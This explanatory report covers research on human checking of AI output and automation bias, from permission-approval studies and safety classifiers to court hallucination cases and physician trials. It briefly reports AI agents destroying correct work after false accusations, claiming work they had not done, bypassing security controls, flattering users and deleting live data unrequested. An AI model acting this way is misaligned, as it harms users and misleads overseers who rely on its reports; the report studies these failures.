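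False assurances in notes about the code made models miss more security holes. DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the holes with true notes but 64% with falsely reassuring ones, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each dropped by 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered any model's accuracy. The DeepSeek model correctly judged 79% of the repaired functions safe with false alarms, up from 67% without them, because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

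When the researchers asked the model to test each note separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, almost the same share as for false alarms. Putting a similar instruction into the main prompt produced an 18-point gain at first, but on new code the gain fell to 7 points and was no longer significant. Verifying the notes in a separate call worked better. On 300 new pairs, it raised the chat model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, though a second model gained only 6 points, which could have been chance. In the filing example, a note saying that all figures agree is this kind of assurance, so a later step should verify it before relying on it.

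A false alarm is more dangerous when the agent can't settle the matter itself. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), agents had correct, finished work when they received a false claim that it had caused a problem. The workspace held evidence that the work was right, but the facts needed to settle the question were on systems the agents couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. Mao and colleagues ran 14 models on 365 tasks and counted a run as damaged if something that depended on the work then failed.

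Claude Sonnet 5 did damage in 12.5% of runs, the lowest rate, and MiniMax-M2.7 did damage in 60.06%, the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol did damage in 48.2%. In one case, a manager wrongly blamed a website's security certificate. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that the site needed the certificate for secure connections and had no replacement, then removed it anyway. Stronger models often did damage after finding the evidence in favor of their work.

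These results mean that false alarms can create new errors as well as take time to read. If an agent tried to correct all 670 flagged statements in the earlier calculation and damaged 12.5% of the 490 that were right, it would add 61 errors. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate it would add 236, more than the 180 real errors the checker had found. The rates come from a test designed to provoke this kind of damage, so ordinary flags may do less harm, but a firm should measure the harm before it lets an agent act on flags unsupervised.

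Across GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, the damage rate fell from 41.9% to 13.2% when the agent had to produce new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. The rate was 11.9% with a gate that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user reconfirmed. The test included only false accusations, so it can't show whether these rules would also make agents refuse corrections they should accept.

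### What still needs a person or another source

Automatic checks are most reliable for claims that a program can look up or recalculate. In the filing example, a program can check the revenue figure, the growth rate and whether a cited page exists. A firm can automate most of these checks if it gives the program the filing and specifies the row and year for each figure.

Other errors remain no matter how many models review the text. If the company misprinted its revenue in its filing, every check against the filing will pass, and only another source could reveal the mistake. If the report omits a large lawsuit, a claim-by-claim checker has no claim to examine, so somebody has to start from the filing and look for what is missing. Calling 4.9% growth an "exceptional year" is a judgement, and two models may agree on it for the same bad reason. If the deciding fact is outside the system, as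 with the security certificate, the agent has to ask someone who can check it.

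## Do people check AI output at work?

People often don't check AI output at work, although the answer depends on the task and on how researchers study the question. In controlled tests, researchers plant an error and measure the share of people who catch it. Usage records cover real work but show only what people clicked. Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Documented cases come to light only after checking has failed.

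### A dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user to approve or reject a command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how carefully people read these requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

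Just 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic ran the same commands through the classifier behind its "auto mode", which reviews each action in place of the user, and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic's counts give the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

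Requiring approval from a person as well as the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116).

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers. Testers who approve quickly get through more requests, so those who reached the fiftieth may have been less careful from the start. Knowing how the vendor chose when the dangerous command appeared would help to separate these explanations, but Anthropic's article doesn't include this.

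With more than a thousand testers, chance could have moved the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The uncertainty is greater because the testers may have behaved differently than they would at work. They weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, so some may have approved requests they would have rejected on their own computers. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. If developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still approve about 59% of them.

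The comparison with the classifier needs more caution because Anthropic built the classifier, reported the test and used the result to support making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The article also doesn't give a false-alarm rate, and the 89% is hard to interpret without one, since a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

The test also didn't involve hallucinations, and the testers arguably had an easier job than the manager in the filing example. They could see the danger in a command by reading the request, at least if they knew the programming language, while the manager has to open another document to discover that $94.2 billion is wrong.

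### Approving commands and rejecting plans

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use. Anthropic suggests that many users approve them by reflex, but the percentage can't establish that, because most of the commands are probably safe. If one request in 500 is dangerous, someone who reads every request and rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.8%, barely less than the 100% approved by someone who reads nothing.

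The tester study makes the 97% approval rate more concerning. Users reject about 3% of ordinary requests, and testers who had already seen 50 requests rejected about 5% of the dangerous ones. If those testers rejected ordinary requests at a similar rate to users, they were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones by then. The two figures come from different groups, so the comparison is only suggestive.

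Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, 13 times the rate for single commands, so they evidently do evaluate some of what the agent gives them. A plan is a single decision written in ordinary language, and the user knows what they wanted. But users may reject a plan because they prefer something else, not because they found an error. The manager in the filing example might object to an outline without a section on debt and still accept the $94.2 billion figure.

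The 97% also excludes every command that ran without a permission request. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run automatically, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests, so any checking had to happen while the agent worked or after it finished.

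Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is better evidence about real work than the tester study, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. Both percentages also describe only flagged sessions, which are not typical.

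### Less care, or a different kind of supervision?

People change how they supervise an AI agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

Anthropic favors the explanation that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It prefers this to the simpler explanation, that people become less careful once the agent has worked well for them for a while, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users interrupted about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work, which lasts until the agent finishes or asks a question, or the user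 stops it.)

More automatic approval would raise interruptions somewhat even if nobody watched more closely, because users who approve every step can reject a bad command and have less need to interrupt. But this effect would have to be very large to explain the whole increase. If sessions contain similar numbers of turns, moving from 20% to 40% automatic approval would raise interruptions from 5% to 9% only if users interrupted about 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the rest. Anthropic points out that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more help from a person.

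Interruptions are an imperfect measure of checking. When Anthropic sorted 500,000 of them by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to continue alone. If the mix of reasons doesn't change with experience, interruptions that supplied context or corrections rose from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. That is still a small share of turns, while automatic approval doubled.

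The users with the most sessions are also unusual. The data cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. People who disliked the agent's work, or found it tiring to supervise, had probably stopped using it before reaching that many. Part of the change with experience may therefore reflect who kept using the agent.

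In Anthropic's records from customers who build their own agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. A model estimated both figures and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. The difference may exist because approving every step of a long task is impractical. It also means that people supervise individual actions least where errors can spread through the most steps.

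Data from outside Anthropic are harder to interpret. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports that supervision was low in more than 80% of long-running turns. Some of that is probably a selection effect, since a turn that somebody stops early doesn't become a long one.

These records don't show whether experienced users are careless, because they don't cover what happens after the agent stops. A developer who approves everything automatically might then test the program and read every changed line, or might accept the result unread. Anthropic also warns that software is unusually easy to supervise, since people can run and test it before release. A financial report can't be tested this way, so an experienced manager who stops checking intermediate figures may have no check left except reading the filing.

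### What employees say about themselves

In University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 66% of employees who use AI reported "having relied on AI output at work" without evaluating it critically. The survey asked how often they had ever done this, and the 66% includes everyone who didn't answer "never". This is the most widely quoted survey result on the subject, but it is quoted as the share who "rely" on AI output without evaluating it, which suggests a regular habit.

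| "At your work, how often have you..." | Never | Rarely | Sometimes to very often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| Put in less effort because of AI | 28% | 21% | 51% |
| Made mistakes because of AI | 44% | 25% | 31% |

It is fairer to say that 42% rely on AI output without checking it at least sometimes. When asked how often they verify the accuracy of AI output before using it, about 56% answered most of the time or always. The two results are compatible, since the same person can usually check AI output and occasionally not. If the same employees answered both questions, at least 22% of them usually verify AI output but have also relied on it unchecked at some point.

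Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports on a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, the part about work covered more than 32,000 employees, 58% of whom intentionally used AI in their jobs. A large sample doesn't correct for people describing themselves too favorably, and University of Melbourne and KPMG expect the answers to understate careless use for that reason, even though the survey was anonymous. The 56% who reported making mistakes because of AI also include only people who knew about their mistakes, and people who never check AI output will know about fewer.

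The answers are also nearly two years old. By "AI", employees then mostly meant chatbots and similar tools, not agents that work alone for an hour. Tasks have since become longer, so people have more output to check, and better models may have given them more reason to trust it.

### Failures that people find hard to notice

In a newer study, *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked at people who delegate whole tasks to agents. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, looking for accounts of agents carrying out tasks in ways users hadn't expected. From samples of the posts, they listed 23 kinds of failure. They then used a model to apply the list to the whole collection and found 4,367 posts that described at least one. One kind was an agent reporting work it hadn't done, which is a hallucination. In one post, an agent claimed to have updated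 15 files, but the user later discovered that it had left one unfinished.

The 4,367 posts make up 2.7% of the collection, but that isn't a failure rate, because people post about what they find interesting or annoying and can't post about failures they didn't notice.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each read short scenarios of five of the 23 kinds of failure and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. Participants tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing across all 23 kinds). For example, they rated bypassing a security control as both serious and easy to miss, and excessive flattery as easy to notice.

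These ratings are opinions about scenarios, so they don't show that people miss serious failures more often. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it less serious and easier to notice than those who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. Unfamiliar failures may just sound worse and harder to notice. The group with experience also leaves out people who never noticed the failure. For example, someone who missed an agent bypassing a security control would report no experience of it.

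The study also suggests that a survey asking employees to recall AI mistakes without prompting them may miss many of the mistakes they noticed. Mittal and colleagues began by asking 73 participants to describe a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 described a specific failure of the relevant kind. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but when 16 of the participants read about it in a scenario, 13 said they had experienced it.

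Participants in the study described how they respond to failures, but the study doesn't measure how often people check. Changing the agent's instructions was the most common longer-term measure they proposed (36%). When an agent had misrepresented its work, they more often turned to checking by hand. After one agent exceeded its task, a participant began reviewing code changes before accepting them "rather than trusting the agent's summary". Claude Code's approval records would not show this habit, although it may be a better check than approving each command.

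### Invented material in court filings

Legal cases are the best-documented examples of AI errors that nobody caught in time, because judges write down what happened. The best known is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York personal injury case against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, records that two lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and filed a document citing at least six court decisions that didn't exist. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

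The lawyers had several chances to catch the error. They could have looked up each decision when ChatGPT first supplied it, and again before they signed the filing. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, but failing to find a decision was a reason to leave it out. They stood by the decisions even after the opposing lawyers and the court questioned the citations, and they submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. They had relied on the same model for confirmation, so they had no independent evidence that the decisions existed.

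In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) recommends comparing a model's legal work with court records. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers free tools for this. A program can do much of the comparison at the research step, but it is less help with an argument that harms the client.

Different kinds of AI errors need to be checked against different sources. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony that a lawyer then used in an appeal. The lawyer needed to compare the draft with the trial record before filing it, because searching a database of court decisions wouldn't reveal the invented testimony.

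Lawyers can also pick up an invented case without using a chatbot. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited a nonexistent precedent. The Guardian understood that it came from an AI response generated during an internet search. The prosecutor could have caught the error during the search by trying to open the judgment instead of relying on the summary. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

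In *Mata*, the opposing lawyers acted as a last check. That safeguard may weaken as more lawyers use the same tools. *'This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario'* (Amir, June 2026) reported that a judge had removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI to argue it.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

A similar failure occurred in consulting in 2025. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps penalize welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. After the department published the report, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o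 tool, and agreed to refund the final installment of its fee. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

Deloitte could have caught these errors right after drafting with an automated check that looked up every reference in a library catalog and searched the judgment for the quotation. Its final reviewers could have done the same by hand. The department could also have checked a sample of the references before it accepted and published the report. If 10% of a report's references are invented, someone who looks up 20 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the invented ones.

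Rudge found the errors without such a procedure. The report credited a law professor with a book Rudge had never heard of. An expert in the field can recognize that a cited work doesn't exist, but a client who hires consultants because it lacks that expertise usually can't.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

By November 23, 2026, Damien Charlotin, the legal researcher who maintains the database, had identified 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin told Robert that this isn't many, all things considered. The count can't confirm or refute that judgment, because it depends on three unknown quantities:

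recorded cases = *F* × *h* × *c*

where *F* is the number of filings that people prepared with AI, *h* is the share of them that reached a court with hallucinated material, and *c* is the chance that the court noticed, wrote about it and Charlotin then found the decision. Nobody knows *F*, and *c* must be below 1. The database includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which someone alleged AI use without confirmation. If 100,000 filings used AI and courts noticed half of the bad ones, 2,334 cases would mean that about 4.7% of the filings contained hallucinations. With 10 million filings, the same count would mean about 0.05%.

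The database is even less useful for estimating how often lawyers check AI output. When a lawyer finds an invented case and deletes it before filing, no court learns of it, so every entry involves a missing or failed check, however often lawyers check overall. The Deloitte report has the same limitation, because nobody publishes a list of consulting reports with real references.

Many entries also don't involve professionals. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 1,492 US entries in October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) classed 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected UK incidents as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers or their firms. Lee warns that these figures don't establish which group makes errors more often. That would require knowing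 how much each group uses AI, and perhaps whether judges examine an unrepresented person's citations more closely.

Recorded cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin, who had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, largely credits better models and tools for the decline. That is plausible, particularly because lawyers appear to be using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

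But the latest quarters are probably incomplete. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, and no more than 117 of those can date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were older cases that Charlotin had only just added. Such late additions will keep raising the third-quarter figure. If the decline remains after these additions, it could mean that models invent fewer cases, that lawyers check more of them, or that the remaining errors are harder for a court to notice.

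## What happens to people's judgement when the AI is wrong?

Wrong advice from an AI makes people less accurate, often less accurate than they would have been alone, and access to the AI tends to make them more confident. Experiments can establish this because the researchers decide who gets advice and when it is wrong. Usage records and court cases are not enough, because they don't show what the same people would have done without the AI.

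### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles that tend to prompt a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Across three studies, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts.

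In Study 1, 359 people each got seven puzzles in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in a window built into the survey. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It sounded confident and added a short explanation either way. Participants could ignore the chatbot or reject its answer.

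People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its advice was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and many of them probably gave the same tempting answer as the chatbot. Comparing the groups gives a better estimate. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, although participants asked for it on only 52.8% of them. If the chatbot affected only the answers of people who consulted it, wrong advice caused about 27 extra errors per 100 consultations (14.3 ÷ 0.528). By the same calculation, correct advice produced about 46 extra right answers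 per 100.

Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they recorded what people answered, not how hard they thought, so a person who studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of over-reliance and weaker evidence of complacency.

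### How often does the AI have to be right?

The three accuracy figures show how reliable the chatbot had to be before access to it helped. If its advice is right a share *a* of the time, people with access solve on average

*a* × 71.0% + (1 − *a*) × 31.5%

of the puzzles. This equals the 45.8% that people solved alone when *a* is 14.3 ÷ 39.5, or about 36%. The rounded effects that Shaw and Nave give in their summary, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 15, put the break-even point at 37.5%. A chatbot that was right more often than that would raise average accuracy.

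The three figures can be compared in this calculation because Shaw and Nave assigned people to the groups at random, and each figure covers every puzzle, including those on which participants never consulted the chatbot. Comparing the 45.8% with results from consultations alone would have been a mistake, because people choose when to ask for help and may ask mainly when they are stuck.

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because it can make sense to defer to a system that is right more often than you are. In their Study 1, for example, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, 5 percentage points more than people without it. If it had been right 95% of the time and people had responded to it the same way, they would have solved 69%.

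The errors that remain are harder to notice, though. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone, and their confidence didn't fall significantly as they received more wrong advice. In Study 3, participants rated their confidence in each answer and were about equally confident after correct and wrong advice. The answers they felt surer of were still more likely to be right, but people who double-check only the answers they doubt would have little reason to pick out the ones that came from bad advice.

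People's rejections of advice are also a poor guide to where the errors are. Suppose the chatbot is right in 950 of 1,000 consultations, and people reject advice at the rates in Study 1. They would reject 10 of the 50 wrong answers and about 69 of the 950 right ones, so nearly nine in ten rejections would be mistakes. People might reject less advice from a more reliable chatbot, which would reduce mistaken rejections but probably let more wrong answers through.

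### Time limits, payment and feedback

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave about half of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle. Without the chatbot, accuracy was 46.9% for people with no time limit and 32.6% for people with one. With access to the chatbot, it was 51.9% and 38.9%. Access therefore raised accuracy by 5 or 6 points in both groups, but the time limit still lowered it by 13 points, compared with 14 points without the chatbot.

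People who used the chatbot at least twice did much better with correct advice than with wrong advice, a difference obscured in the averages. Under time pressure, they solved 71.3% of puzzles with correct advice, well above the rate for people working alone with unlimited time, but only 12.1% with wrong advice. These people chose to use the chatbot, so they may have differed from other participants in other ways.

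Study 3 tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the other group. The table shows accuracy in each condition and the break-even point it implies.

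| | Alone | Correct advice | Wrong advice | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduced cognitive surrender. People did reject more wrong advice, but the harm from having a wrong chatbot available didn't shrink. Without payment and feedback, people scored 11.7 points lower with wrong advice than they did alone. With payment and feedback, they scored 18.7 points lower, because their scores had risen more when they worked alone than when they had wrong advice. A chatbot that was right half the time also no longer helped these motivated people, who solved 63.3% of puzzles with it and 64.2% without it.

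The better people are at a task, the more reliable an AI has to be to help them. The exact break-even points in Study 3 are uncertain, because each participant did only one puzzle alone, and chance could easily move the 53% by 20 percentage points in either direction. The study also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback, which showed participants that the chatbot made mistakes.

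### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Participants in Shaw and Nave's studies had to give an answer. At work, a person can also abstain, for instance by leaving a figure out of a report until somebody has confirmed it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice affects whether people abstain. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

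The advice came from the model Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with wrong answers saved from the first one. This time, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

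In Study 2, participants who weren't paid for accuracy answered 28% of the questions correctly without AI and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. Those with access to AI answered 10% correctly and rated their confidence at 76. They declined only 1% of the questions, compared with 17% without AI, and got about 89% wrong, compared with 55%. Since the share of correct answers was lower with AI, it evidently led some people to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have been right, not just when they would have said "I don't know".

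Payment changed this only a little. In another part of Study 2, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. As with AA-Omniscience's net score, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI asked for advice slightly less often (on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4), and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. But they still declined only about 2% of the questions. On those averages, someone with AI would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, and someone without it about 8 cents. Someone who declined every question would lose nothing.

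Marcoccia and colleagues thought participants might have forgotten the payment rule, so in Study 3 they displayed it with every question. The share of questions that participants declined to answer rose from 2% to 8% with AI and from 32% to 41% without it. They had predicted that payment would make people more willing to say "I don't know", but less so when they had access to AI. None of the three studies with payment confirmed that AI weakened the effect of payment. AI made people much less willing to decline, and payment sometimes made them slightly more willing, but there was no sign that one effect depended on the other.

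In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. Without payment, people declined to answer 1% of questions when they saw advice and 35% when they didn't. Seeing advice also lowered correct answers from 27% to 7%. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people asking for advice, which matters in workflows such as the filing example, where the manager receives a finished report without having asked for any particular figure. Payment raised correct answers among people who saw advice from 7% to 14%. They couldn't avoid seeing the advice, so they must have rejected more of it when paid.

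Following advice that is nearly always wrong can still be sensible delegation, contrary to what Marcoccia and colleagues argue, because whether it is sensible to trust advice depends on what a person could know at the time. Participants didn't learn which model they were using or whether its answers were right. When Marcoccia and colleagues tested some of the leading models of the time, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all of them failed the hardest question but often got the others right, so someone used to such models could reasonably have expected good advice. If correct advice had raised accuracy to, say, 90%, the break-even point for the unpaid group in Study 2 would have been only about 23%. The experiments show what wrong advice does to people who can't tell that it is wrong, but not that people would keep following a source they knew to be unreliable.

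### Physicians given wrong advice

Doctors can use their knowledge of diagnosis to question a model's output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional recommendations from GPT-4o. One group got the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

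Three other physicians graded the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with the unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The physician's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the unchanged group and 76.1% in the flawed group. If these averages cover all six cases and the sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the loss on the three flawed cases was about twice the average loss. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some of those assigned the flawed set never saw the errors.

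The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The physicians' training didn't protect them completely, but it may have helped; the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. Part of the loss seems avoidable. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a trial with 72 physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, warning cues raised scores by 7.6 points.

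Other experiments did include a baseline without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than without AI. It also reports that correct recommendations made an accurate decision ten times as probable. This must refer to the odds, because probability cannot rise tenfold if people are already right more than 10% of the time.

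Explanations may not help people spot bad AI advice. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the model also explained its predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Some physicians have the opposite problem and rely on a model too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 50 physicians either GPT-4 and conventional resources or conventional resources alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, which wasn't a significant difference. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians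 without it. The physicians would probably have done better if they had copied its answers.

Later trials found more benefit. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two of them. In one, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the other, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in either trial. The paper adds that reviews of such trials find a benefit on average, but that results vary widely between studies and there is a substantial risk that disappointing results went unpublished.

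### Specialists reading images

Experience offers some protection when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

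| Radiologists' experience | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between correct and wrong advice was about 37 points for the most experienced radiologists and about 60 points for the least experienced. The gap for the most experienced was close to the 39.5 points in Shaw and Nave's first study. Real mammography software may be wrong less often, or make errors that are easier to recognize, so these percentages don't show how often radiologists would miss a real system's mistakes.

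*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a working AI system that made its own errors. In the study, 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with the AI's estimate on the screen. With AI, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had 10 seconds per image.

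Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA testing. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side followed the AI to the wrong one. The researchers report this as an automation bias rate of 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. In another 29 cases, the AI led an expert to correct a wrong first estimate. Following the AI did slightly more harm than good on this measure, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

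The 7% is not directly comparable with the 80% in Shaw and Nave's first study because the denominators differ. Shaw and Nave divided by the number of times people received wrong advice, whereas Rosbach and colleagues divided by all judgements made with AI, including those where the advice was right. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for 5 of the 20 images, for example, it would have given wrong advice in 140 judgements, and the 38 switches would be 27% of those. The rate would be higher among experts who had been right to begin with.

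Some of the 38 switches may also have been unrelated to the AI. Experts' estimates of tumor cells vary widely, and a person who judges the same image twice may, by chance, give one estimate above 25% and one below. Having some of the experts do the second round without AI would have shown how often that happens.

The AI's influence is more directly visible in a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, where the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. Under time pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Harmful switches were equally common with and without time pressure (19 of 280 judgements in each condition), but their average error was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points instead of 19.4. Experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI.

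When the AI is good, people who rely on it less lose some of its benefit. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased answers removed much of the benefit. Inexperienced people can gain the most from correct advice and are often harmed the most by wrong advice, so a firm that gives AI to its junior staff should measure both effects.

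### From puzzles to skilled work

Experiments with puzzles and film trivia indicate the direction of wrong advice's effect in other settings much more reliably than its size. In every group studied, from laboratory volunteers to radiologists, people were less accurate with wrong advice than with correct advice, and in several experiments they were less accurate than with no advice. The size of the effect depends on what people know and what they can check.

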